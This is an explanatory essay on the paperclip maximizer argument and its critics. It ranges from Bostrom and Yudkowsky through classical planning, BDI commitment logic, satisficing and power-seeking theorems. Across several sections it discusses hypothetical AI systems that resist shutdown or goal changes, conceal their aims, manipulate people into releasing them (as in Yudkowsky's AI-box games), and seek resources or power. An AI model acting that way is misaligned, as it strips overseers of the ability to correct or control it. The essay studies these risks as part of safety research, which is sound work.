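# Do AI agents treat their goals as things to maximize? The paperclip maximizer and its critics

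## What the paperclip argument says and what it assumes

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips and the machinery for making them. It kills people because they are made of material it can use, not because it has a grudge against them. Writers on AI safety tell the story to argue that even a harmless goal can be dangerous if the system pursuing it is powerful enough and never stops. Although it has become the standard example in the subject, many philosophers, journalists and AI researchers think it is a bad one because they doubt that any real system would treat a goal that way. Companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, so this doubt can be partly tested by looking at how those agents treat the goals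 people give them.

### Two versions of the story

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper on what motivations people should give a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. The paper mentions paperclips twice. Bostrom first warns readers not to picture such a system as a human being. It might serve humanity with no urge to rebel, or it might equally have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Later he explains how a machine could end up with the paperclip goal. Well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine would then convert "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The paper doesn't mention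 a paperclip company or anyone ordering paperclips.

Retellings of the argument added the instruction to maximise. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) gives the version most people know, in which a stationery company tells its AI to maximise paperclip production and the AI uses up all available matter, including living things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long complained about that telling and believes the paperclips were his idea. In March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list about a hostile AI devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. It is unclear who thought of the example first, since Bostrom must have written the paper before he presented it. On the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where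 much of this debate takes place, *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom, and the later *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* credited Yudkowsky.

The difference in meaning matters more than who came first. Yudkowsky explained his version in a podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Someone had argued that humans should not stand in the way of whatever smarter beings create, since it would surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that an AI scaled up without the right safeguards would end up with more or less random goals, and that what best satisfied them might be a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. The paperclip stands for anything that remains worthless however broad-minded one tries to be. In this version, nobody asks the AI to make paperclips. Yudkowsky said that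 people at Google are not foolish enough to do that, and that the hard part is getting any intended goal into a system and keeping it there.

The paperclip argument has an order version, in which people state the wrong goal and the system pursues it as stated, and an accident version, in which people aim at a sensible goal and training produces a different one. Alignment researchers call these failures outer and inner misalignment, respectively. Bostrom's example is closer to the order version, because the fault lies in what the programmers designed. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, illustrates both versions with John and his AI, Mary. In one, John tells Mary to fetch as many paperclips as she can, and she takes him literally, with disastrous results. In the other, he asks for ten paperclips, or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary makes mountains of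 paperclips anyway, because some quirk of her training left her liking them.

A common reply is that any AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that John did not mean it. This is a serious reply to the order version, but it does little to answer the accident version, where Mary may understand perfectly what John wants and not act on it.

### Goals and utilities, with a small example

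*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A goal here is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. Whether a machine has goals as people do is a separate question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it makes sense to ascribe goals and beliefs to a system to the extent that this helps describe and predict its behavior. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. Measuring a system's goals would require a more exact definition, which the paper invites mathematicians to work on.

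Suppose an office manager asks an agent to restock the paperclip drawer, and there are two suppliers. Supplier A will certainly deliver 100 clips. Supplier B is equally likely to deliver 250 clips or none.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number showing how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

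$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and $u(o)$ is its utility. If the agent's utility is the number of clips, supplier A has an expected utility of 100 and supplier B has 0.5 × 250 + 0.5 × 0 = 125, so the agent buys from B. If its utility is 1 when the drawer holds at least 100 clips and 0 otherwise, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.5, so it buys from A.

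An agent that values every additional paperclip has what one may call a maximization target, a quantity of which more is always better. An agent that only needs 100 paperclips in the drawer has an achievement goal, a condition to bring about, after which it stops. Both maximize expected utility, so the phrase "utility maximizer" does not by itself settle whether an agent will want the whole planet. Economists and game theorists nonetheless define an agent as a utility maximizer, one that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) and picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Math for AI safety* gives a rival definition, in which an agent is an active predictor and its goal is expressed as a probability distribution instead of a utility function.

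To buy from either supplier, the agent needs money in the account and a working connection, and it must still be running when the supplier replies. These are instrumental goals, wanted because they help to achieve something else. Yudkowsky likes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that an AI whose only job is to fetch coffee can't bring the coffee if it is dead. In 2012 Bostrom generalised the point into what people now call instrumental convergence, the claim that certain instrumental goals, most obviously staying in operation, are useful for so many final goals in so many situations that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

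### Any intelligence with almost any goal

The story also requires a very intelligent system to have a trivial goal, which many people find implausible. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that this is possible, because more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any goal. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky defends it with a thought experiment in which a visitor from another dimension offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We could make paperclips very effectively. We would keep growing food and doing research, and we would defend ourselves if attacked, because all of that would help us keep making them. None of this competence depends on our reason for wanting paperclips, so a system that wanted them for their own sake could be just as effective. In his account, a maximizer only needs to work out which course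 of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then take it.

The argument for the orthogonality thesis is a good reason to think a highly intelligent system could have a goal like making paperclips, but it leaves open which goals training tends to produce. Yudkowsky objects a little to the word "orthogonality", because making a human smarter may well change what that human values. A paperclip maximizer is, by construction, a mind whose values do not change. The thesis counters the view that wisdom follows logically from intelligence, but someone can accept it and still think that a system trained on human writing will probably pick up human concerns.

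### The argument in steps

Stripped of the stationery, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An AI system gets a goal. Its developers or users give it one, or it acquires one that nobody chose.
2. That goal becomes what the system acts for. The system plans by it, chooses between actions by it, and keeps it.
3. The system maximizes the goal, treating it as a quantity of which more is always better.
4. No amount is enough. One more paperclip always adds something, so carrying on always beats stopping.
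5. The system deals with resources and human resistance accordingly. Matter and energy are inputs, and people who might shut it down or change its goal are obstacles.

The order version and the accident version differ only at step 1. A goal can also come from another AI agent. *Math for AI safety* points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a hacking goal from another agent, not from a human.

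Bostrom gives an argument for step 2. If your top goal is X, and turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you will not rationally do it. He adds that this need not hold for humans, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal. It holds for a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and he recommends building superintelligence that way so that a friendly system would stay friendly. The same permanence makes the paperclip machine frightening. In a mailing-list exchange the following year, Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for, move on to report covers, and eventually give up on sticking paper together. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, made Bostrom's point less formally by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that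 only wants paperclips.

The paperclip stories assume step 3. Bostrom's machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and Yudkowsky's has a utility function with a paperclip-shaped maximum. The stories illustrate what follows from maximizing but give no reason to expect it. The main support for step 3 comes from coherence arguments, which hold that an agent can be led into needless losses if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. Step 4 then follows if the goal is to maximize something. Defenders also extend it to limited goals, such as making exactly one million paperclips, arguing that the system can never be quite certain it has counted right.

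Step 5 adds a premise about power. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to defeat any interference. In the LessWrong wiki's version, the system improves its own intelligence because a smarter system makes more paperclips. The wiki also describes another possible route, in which a fairly narrow trick defeats a society already run largely by machines.

### Where the critics get off

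Those who deny step 1 say that an AI would never acquire the dangerous goal. According to Harris in the MIRI transcript, the physicist David Deutsch expects AI to be an extension of ourselves, with values that continue ours as a teenager's do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more pointed case against both versions of the step, in which the goal comes from an order or from an accident in training. On orders, the paper argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent system would understand morality or instructions so poorly that it would need its goals in this crude form. It describes asking a present-day language model whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. On accidents, the paper replies that the known cases of training gone astray, such as game-playing agents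 that collect keys and ignore the chests, often involve very simple systems and come nowhere near the required scale. The refusal is weaker evidence than the point about scale, because it shows what the model knows and not what it would do in the middle of a task.

A larger group denies step 2, at least for current systems. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports the view that the argument suits machines trained by reinforcement learning, where a program repeatedly tries actions and a numerical reward shapes what it comes to do. On this view, such a program has something like a motive, and a reward tied to paperclip output could send it badly wrong, but language models are a different kind of thing. The distinction is blurry, because developers also train language models by reinforcement, including through the human-feedback method that Brown describes. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs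 Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* instead argues that today's leading systems learned to model human writing and have turned out much more human than Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky could have anticipated.

The main rival to the paperclip picture follows from this. It concerns language-model agents, which are large language models run in a loop with tools so that they can take many steps towards a task. On this view, such an agent interprets a goal as a person would, including its unstated limits. If asked for paperclips, it would order a few boxes, leave the rest of the budget unspent and treat the job as finished.

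The best-known academic defence of the rival view is *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. They claim that language agents reduce the problems of specifying the wrong reward (roughly, the order version) and of a system generalising to the wrong goal (the accident version). They also claim that these agents are easier to interpret, because their goals are written in ordinary language that people can read. They therefore dispute step 1 as well as step 2.

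Müller and Cannon raise a subtler objection to step 2. They suggest that an agent general enough to model its overseers as adversaries may not hold one simple goal fixed, and that an agent that does hold one fixed may not be general enough to model them that way. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that people's power to override an AI is an obstacle to almost any goal it might have, answers that the goal need only be settled in practice, not simple or fixed by design. The paper concedes that it assumes, rather than proves, that capability and a settled goal go together.

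Research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog casts doubt on step 3. The researchers split the errors of leading reasoning models into a systematic part and a part that varies incoherently, and found that incoherence accounts for a growing share of failures as tasks get harder and chains of reasoning get longer. They contrast this with the paperclip maximizer, which fails by consistently pursuing one wrong thing. Those who read goals as conditions to reach can accept that a system steadily acts for its goal and still reject step 4, because the system can stop once the drawer is full.

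On step 5, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said on Harris's podcast that if an AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky answers that a clever system would not reveal itself and that humans can be manipulated. He once played a confined AI in a text chat with a man who would get ten dollars for keeping him locked in, and the man let him out. The operator of the mailing list where the dispute began still doubted that anything could persuade him, so Yudkowsky challenged him to a game as well. Informal games between people show only that a determined talker can succeed.

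Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes this step on theoretical grounds. He thinks the definition of instrumental convergence has always been too unclear to yield real predictions, and that even on its most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour worse than a good model should. He says he is not an expert in the field. *The Veto Variable* suggests a milder amendment. Humans are many people with competing interests, and a sophisticated agent that took this into account might leave the off switch alone and instead try to gain influence or make itself indispensable, so that people became less inclined to use the switch.

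## Goals as conditions to reach: classical planning and belief-desire-intention agents

For decades before the paperclip story, researchers in AI planning, which works out sequences of actions, treated a goal as a condition to reach. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s. Of the 67 papers that described a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success, 55 counted a plan as successful if a stated condition held when the plan ended, and treated all successful plans as equally good. In reinforcement learning, another branch of AI, an agent normally tries to collect as much reward as it can, which is closer to a maximization target, so the word "goal" has had both meanings in AI.

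### A planner that stops at ten paperclips

The planning tradition takes much of its form from STRIPS, a program for planning a robot's movements that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in *STRIPS* (1971). A problem for STRIPS consists of a starting description of the world, a set of actions and a goal. The description is a list of logical formulas, such as AT(B, b) for "object B is at place b", and the goal is another formula of the same kind. Each action has a precondition that must hold before the robot can take the action, a list of facts the action makes false and a list of facts it makes true.

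Suppose a robot stands at the door of an office, where twelve loose paperclips and an empty box are on the desk. The goal is that clips 1 to 10 are in the box, and two actions are enough to reach it.

| Action | Precondition | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(m, n) | robot at m | robot at m | robot at n |
| drop(c) | robot at desk, clip c on desk | clip c on desk | clip c in box |

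STRIPS would then work roughly like this.

1. It tries to prove the goal from the starting description and fails. What is missing from the unfinished proof, here ten facts of the form "clip c in box", is the difference it has to remove.
2. It looks for an action that would add one of the missing facts, and finds drop(clip 1).
3. That action needs the robot to be at the desk, which isn't yet true, so being at the desk becomes a subgoal. The action go(door, desk) achieves it.
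4. It applies both actions to its description of the world and tries the proof again. Nine facts are still missing.
5. It carries on in the same way until the tenth clip is in the box. The proof now succeeds, and STRIPS returns an eleven-step plan and exits.

If the ten clips had been in the box from the start, the proof would have succeeded at step 1 and the plan would have had no steps.

Two clips stay on the desk, but a plan that dropped all twelve in the box would also satisfy the goal. STRIPS leaves the last two alone because it works back from missing facts and ends its search at the first success. An earlier technical note by Nilsson and Fikes (1970), also titled *STRIPS*, gives another example of a goal that leaves part of the outcome open. The robot has to get object B to place k and make sure that object C is not at place c. It pushes C to where B is, because it has to go there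 next anyway, and then pushes B to k. The goal would have allowed C to be anywhere except c.

### Good enough, valid and cheapest

Economists had a similar argument about people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in 1955, Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and plentiful knowledge, stable preferences and enough skill in calculation to find the best option open to him. Simon doubted that this was a good model of real choices. His alternative was satisficing, which means accepting an option that passes a set threshold. Reva Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, where he amended the view that administrators maximize. An office manager who needs 100 clips for under five dollars can satisfice by calling suppliers in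 turn and ordering from the first that qualifies, whereas maximizing would require hearing from all of them.

A planner that accepts any valid plan is like the satisficing manager. In the office, the robot could walk back to the door after each of the first nine clips before returning for the next, which would take 29 steps instead of 11. Both plans end with ten clips in the box, so a planner with only that goal has no reason to prefer the shorter one. Many planners therefore look for the plan that uses the fewest steps or resources. These planners do optimize, but they minimize what they use to reach a fixed result, whereas the paperclip maximizer tries to increase the result itself.

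How reassuring this is depends on which costs the planner counts, because a goal condition limits what the agent tries to bring about but not what it may do to get there. If the planner counts only steps, the best plan for collecting ten clips might be to pull them off a colleague's report. A planner that counts no costs is worse still. Haddawy and Hanks remark that the simple model may suit agents that must achieve their goals "aggressively and at all costs", but that it cannot express a request such as running errands while being careful with fuel.

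### When an agent gives up a goal

STRIPS is finished once it has a plan, but a robot carrying out the plan in a busy office also needs some rule for when to keep going and when to give up. Such rules were a central concern of people working on belief-desire-intention agents, which Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe as possibly the best known model of agents that reason about what to do. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the states it would like to bring about, and intentions are what it has settled on doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that intentions are not just a mixture of beliefs and desires, because settling on something affects how a person reasons afterwards. Rao and Georgeff (1995) had in mind uses such as air traffic control, telecommunications networks and space vehicles.

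In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque set out when an agent can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it is not yet true, and will not give up until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. They called an agent fanatically committed if it would drop its goal only in these two cases. A goal can also be relative to a reason, and the agent may then also drop it if it comes to believe that the reason no longer holds.

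Suppose the robot is filling the box because someone wants to post it at noon. It stops when it counts ten clips in the box, or when it finds that the building has only eight and there is no way of getting more. If the person cancels the parcel, a fanatical robot keeps filling the box, while a robot whose goal depended on the parcel stops. In each case, whether the robot stops depends on what it believes. If it miscounts nine clips as ten, it will stop too early, and if its camera never shows it the tenth clip, it may never stop.

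Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, turned differences of this kind into three types of commitment.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Only eight clips exist | The parcel is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | gives up | keeps trying |
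| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | gives up | gives up, if the cancellation removes the goal |

Written out, the rule for single-minded commitment is

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p) \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\big(\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\ \textsf{U}\ (\text{BEL}(p) \lor \lnot\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond p))\big)$$

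Here $p$ is the condition the agent wants, BEL means "the agent believes", $\Diamond$ means "sooner or later" and $\textsf{U}$ means "until". "Inevitable" means that something holds on every possible future, and "optional" means that it holds on at least one. Blind commitment leaves out the part after $\lor$. Open-minded commitment replaces believing that $p$ is possible with having $p$ as a goal. The open-minded robot gives up on ten clips when there are only eight because, in this logic, an agent can't have a goal it believes is unachievable.

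Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. They prove that, under this assumption, an agent with blind commitment will eventually believe it has succeeded. If there are only eight clips, that belief is false. To prove that the agent will actually succeed, they assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents will often fall short of this.

None of these rules does much to weaken Bostrom's argument that a system will keep its goal. His argument is about a top goal, and a robot that fills a box because someone wants to post it is acting for something further. It can drop the clips when the parcel is cancelled and still keep its top goal of helping the sender. Under open-minded commitment, an intention lasts as long as the goal does, but the rule doesn't specify what would change the goal. More capable agents will also give up goals as impossible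 less often. An office robot may conclude that it can't get a tenth clip, but a system that can order clips or bend its own wire will seldom have reason to. Some language-model agents keep trying even when a task really is impossible.

The logic gives a sensible account of intention, but it does not prevent an agent from causing harm that it foresees and does not intend. Rao and Georgeff wanted it to allow for someone who intends to have a tooth filled and knows that this will hurt, but does not intend the pain. In the same way, a robot could intend to fill the box and know that this will leave a colleague's report in loose pages, without intending the mess.

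### Conditions to keep true

Getting ten clips into the box is an achievement goal, whereas a maintenance goal is a condition to keep true over a period, such as having at least ten clips in the box all day while people take clips out. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from nine to five. Even if the room is in that range at ten in the morning, the agent has to keep checking until five.

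A maintenance goal still differs from a maximization target, because an eleventh clip in the box has no value of its own, though it may be useful as a reserve in case someone takes one. An agent told to keep the box stocked indefinitely would have a lasting reason to hold spare clips and to stay switched on, so it matters a good deal whether the person who sets the goal gives it an end time. Rao and Georgeff noticed that maintenance goals fit poorly with their assumption that every intention ends at some point, and suggested a way to exempt them.

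### Goals that conflict and actions that fail

Treating goals as conditions works well when an agent can reach all of them and its actions do what it expects. If the robot has to fill the box and seal some letters, but has enough battery for only one job, a planner that treats both as a single condition finds no plan. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals in general give an agent no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, and "no guidance whatever" when no plan does.

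Choosing which goals to pursue when resources are too limited to achieve them all is usually called over-subscription planning. A common solution is to maximize net benefit, which is the total value of the goals achieved minus the cost of the plan. Suppose the battery holds five units of charge, filling the box uses four and sealing the letters uses two. If the box is worth 6 and the letters 5, on the same scale as the cost, then filling the box has a net benefit of 2 and sealing the letters has a net benefit of 3, so the robot seals the letters. The robot is now maximizing a quantity, but that quantity can't exceed 5, which the robot would reach by doing both jobs with a larger battery.

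Uncertainty changes the meaning of a goal more deeply. Classical planners generally assume that the agent knows the starting state, that actions always have the same effects and that nothing else changes the world. Without these assumptions, there may be no plan that is sure to succeed, and the natural replacement for "reach the goal" is "maximize the probability of reaching it". For a plan and a goal $G$ this probability is

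$$P(G \mid \text{plan}) = \sum_{c\,:\,G \text{ true at the end of } c} P(c \mid \text{plan})$$

where $c$ runs over the complete courses that events could take.

Suppose the robot's gripper misses the box one time in ten, and a clip that misses stays on the desk. If the robot tries each clip once, it has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of ending with all ten in the box. Planning a second try for each clip that misses raises this to about 90%, and a third try raises it to 99%. Each extra try adds less than the one before, but a robot that maximizes the probability with no penalty for extra tries can always do better by allowing for one more, even though its goal is limited to ten clips. If each further round of tries instead carries a penalty of 0.05, on a scale where a full box is worth 1, the robot plans only three rounds, because a fourth would add less than 0.01 to the probability.

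Haddawy and Hanks show that choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal is the same as maximizing expected utility only when utility takes two values, a high one if the goal holds at the end and a low one if it doesn't. The agent that bought 100 paperclips from the reliable supplier had this kind of utility function. An agent that also has preferences about how close it gets to the goal, how long it takes or what resources it uses needs more than a goal formula.

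### What people add when they turn goals into utilities

Wellman and Doyle thought that planners needed preferences as well as goals, as did Haddawy and Hanks, but the two pairs took different approaches. Wellman and Doyle treat preferences over outcomes as basic and goals as a convenient approximation to them. Their main example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took, how many it has and whether it slipped on a peel, and many of them are worse for the monkey than some in which it has none. They therefore define a goal as a condition that an agent prefers to its opposite when everything else is equal. Under this definition, a monkey can have the goal of getting bananas without being willing to break a leg for them.

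Under this definition, whether something counts as a goal can depend on how one divides up the possible outcomes. For example, a person may want to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather. Wearing it is then a goal under one division of the outcomes but not under another. Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for a more basic goal, such as staying dry. They also prove that a set of goals leaves many outcomes unranked. Determining a single rational choice requires knowing how strongly the agent wants each goal and how the goals affect one another.

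Haddawy and Hanks instead change what a goal is. In their model a goal can be partly satisfied, can have a soft deadline, and can be worth more or less than the resources spent on it. With the simplest assumptions, the utility of a course of events is

$$U(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\, U_i(c) + k_r\, U_r(c)$$

where $U_i$ measures how well the agent has satisfied goal $i$, $U_r$ measures what it has used up, and the weights $k$ show how much of one the agent would give up for another. The formula works only if the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on how well the agent has satisfied the others. Having a truck both loaded and fueled by seven has to count as one goal, since either half is of little use alone.

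The original goals don't determine these numbers, so a person has to supply them. Each goal needs one function for partial success and another for lateness. The person also has to supply at least one function for resources, the weights, and the agent's attitude to risk, such as whether it prefers a plan that is usually adequate to one that is usually excellent and occasionally disastrous. In return, the agent can handle requests like fetching three books from the library, or two if the third is out. But it loses some of the simplicity that made goals attractive. Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal lets a planner decide when to stop by checking only the plan it has. With an arbitrary utility function, a planner has to compare its plan with others before it knows whether it has done well enough.

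Utilities make it easy to write down a goal with no natural stopping point, though using them doesn't by itself turn a limited goal into an unlimited one, as the choice between the two paperclip suppliers showed. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, the goal is to deliver as many tomatoes as possible to a warehouse. More tomatoes are always better, but the agent can deliver at most ten tons an hour, and deliveries start losing value at noon and are worth nothing after midnight. The limits come from the delivery capacity and from the value a person assigned to late tomatoes.

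## Why a limited goal can still call for unlimited effort

The robot with the unreliable gripper could always improve its chances by planning one more try. Defenders of the paperclip argument make the same point when someone suggests avoiding the problem by asking for a fixed number of paperclips. A planner like STRIPS would stop at ten, but an agent that maximizes the probability of having ten has no reason to stop, because that probability never quite reaches 1.

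### One million paperclips and one cauldron

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines telling an AI to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes and counts them, but it never assigns zero probability to the possibility that its memories are false or that it hallucinated the whole production run. Checking again makes these possibilities a little less likely, so continuing has a higher expected utility than stopping. The same is true of building better checking equipment, and the AI ends up turning the planet into computers that recount paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips, along with Bostrom's name for the outcome, "infrastructure profusion".

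Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as executive director of MIRI, uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom won't stop. Soares treats the broom as a program that predicts the score each action will get and picks one with a high prediction. The score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, so extra buckets earn nothing in themselves. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

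Soares blames Mickey's score, which leaves out nearly everything else he cares about, and the program, which tries to make the expected score as high as it can. Mickey wanted a broom that would fill the cauldron and "not try too hard". Soares adds that giving the whole system a limited goal may not be enough, because one of its parts could be maximizing something of its own, such as its use of memory.

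### What one more check is worth

Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that an agent which spends $r$ units of resources on checking still has a 0.000001/$r$ chance of having made an error. Its expected utility is

$$EU(r) = 1 - \frac{0.000001}{r}$$

With one unit this comes to 0.999999, and with ten units to 0.9999999. As with the robot's extra tries, another unit always adds something, so the agent wants every unit it can get. The exact curve is made up, but the same is true of any curve where more resources always remove a little more error.

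Now suppose that each unit also costs the agent 0.000000001:

$$EU(r) = 1 - \frac{0.000001}{r} - 0.000000001\,r$$

Another unit is worth using as long as it reduces the chance of error by more than the penalty for using it, which is 0.000000001. The chance of error falls at a rate of 0.000001/$r^2$, which equals that penalty when $r^2$ = 1,000, so the best $r$ is about 32. The table shows what the agent loses at different levels of effort, in billionths of the value of success.

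| Units spent | Loss from possible error | Cost of the units | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 32 | 31 | 32 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

With a charge per unit of only a billionth of what success is worth, the agent does best to use 32 units instead of everything it can get. Making the charge a million times smaller raises the best $r$ only a thousandfold, to about 32,000. The alarming conclusion therefore holds only if the agent gives no weight at all to anything besides its goal.

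People's goals are rarely like that. Someone who has counted the cash in a till twice has other things to do, and may also care about things that endless checking would destroy. But giving an agent several limited goals doesn't solve the problem. If an AI wants one designer suit, one handbag and one watch, the goals compete for its time only until it has all three. After that, it can devote all its effort to checking that none of them is fake.

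### Caps, costs and deadlines

The million-paperclip goal already has a cap on its utility, since an extra paperclip adds nothing. The agent has no reason to want more paperclips, but it still has a reason to want more certainty that it has made a million. A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) pointed out that it also matters where the cap goes. Suppose the cap is nine paperclips and the agent can take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them. The expected number is ten, so an agent that caps the expected number would accept the gamble. An agent that caps the number in each outcome before averaging finds the gamble almost worthless and makes nine paperclips. Capping each outcome rules out such long shots, but Armstrong still expects an agent with a capped utility to count its paperclips obsessively.

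Another commenter suggested penalizing anything above the target. But Bostrom's AI already has to make exactly one million paperclips, and a penalty for making too many just gives it another mistake to check for.

Penalizing effort works better, provided that the penalty covers everything that matters. A penalty on the agent's own computing time would miss resources that it takes from other people. It could also favor a drastic plan over a modest one if the drastic plan takes little computing time to start. For example, a small program that copies itself might take the agent very little time to write and then go on checking long after the agent has stopped. Whoever sets the penalty has to think of these effects in advance, which brings back the goal-specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that pursuing it as stated gives what was wanted.

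Deadlines are a more promising way to limit effort. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or making itself more intelligent would only delay the milk. But after delivering it, the AI could still turn the Earth into computers to confirm that the milk had arrived, and fetch another quart if it hadn't. "Deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" is safer, because after ten minutes, checking can't change whether the AI succeeded. This assumes that the AI cares about the delivery and not about how sure it is afterwards. An order for a million paperclips today is safer for the same reason.

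So a goal that is narrow in scale needs to be narrow in time as well. But a time limit doesn't restrict what the agent does before the deadline, and a system that can run thousands of copies of itself can do far more in ten minutes than a person can. Short deadlines therefore protect people less as agents become faster.

### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a set threshold, so it seems not to maximize at all. In Armstrong's example, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips and its threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it stops making and counting them.

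Armstrong thought satisficing was less safe than it looks if the agent can rewrite itself. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. A world with a maximizer therefore has at least as much expected utility as a world with a satisficer for the same goal. So if a satisficer has a plan that passes its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer with the same goal will pass too, and this is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous unless their programming firmly rules out this change.

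The argument has an obvious weakness, which is that a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to change. One commenter described a case where a satisficer does need to. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and have an expected total of 9, so before the toss Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

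Cases like Sally's show that the change can be necessary, but they have to be set up with some care. Ordinarily, a threshold permits the change without requiring it, and whether the agent makes it depends largely on the order in which it considers its options. An office manager who phones suppliers in turn will order from one of them long before thinking about more drastic measures. An AI that writes software easily might consider building a maximizer fairly early in its search.

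Extreme plans can also pass the threshold without any rewriting. Taking over the world's steel industry would produce at least nine paperclips, and the threshold doesn't penalize that plan. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, formalized this point in 2021 by modeling a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose a robot can take some cherries now, or go through a door and choose between apples and bananas. If only one fruit is good enough, the robot has to go through the door in two of the three possible cases. Power, such as staying switched on or having resources, likewise brings more outcomes within reach. Turner showed that, for most ways of reassigning utilities, such a satisficer leans towards the larger set of outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later conference paper, extends the result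 to a range of decision procedures, from optimal ones to random ones.

The theorem's "most ways of reassigning utilities" include many goals that nobody would give an AI, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular goal. It also concerns agents that choose outcomes at random, which is different from acting at random. Turner points out that a Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten, but one that heads for a randomly chosen ending usually has to survive the first level. The theorem doesn't cover procedures with a built-in bias towards ordinary behavior, such as imitating people.

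### Choosing among the better things a person might do

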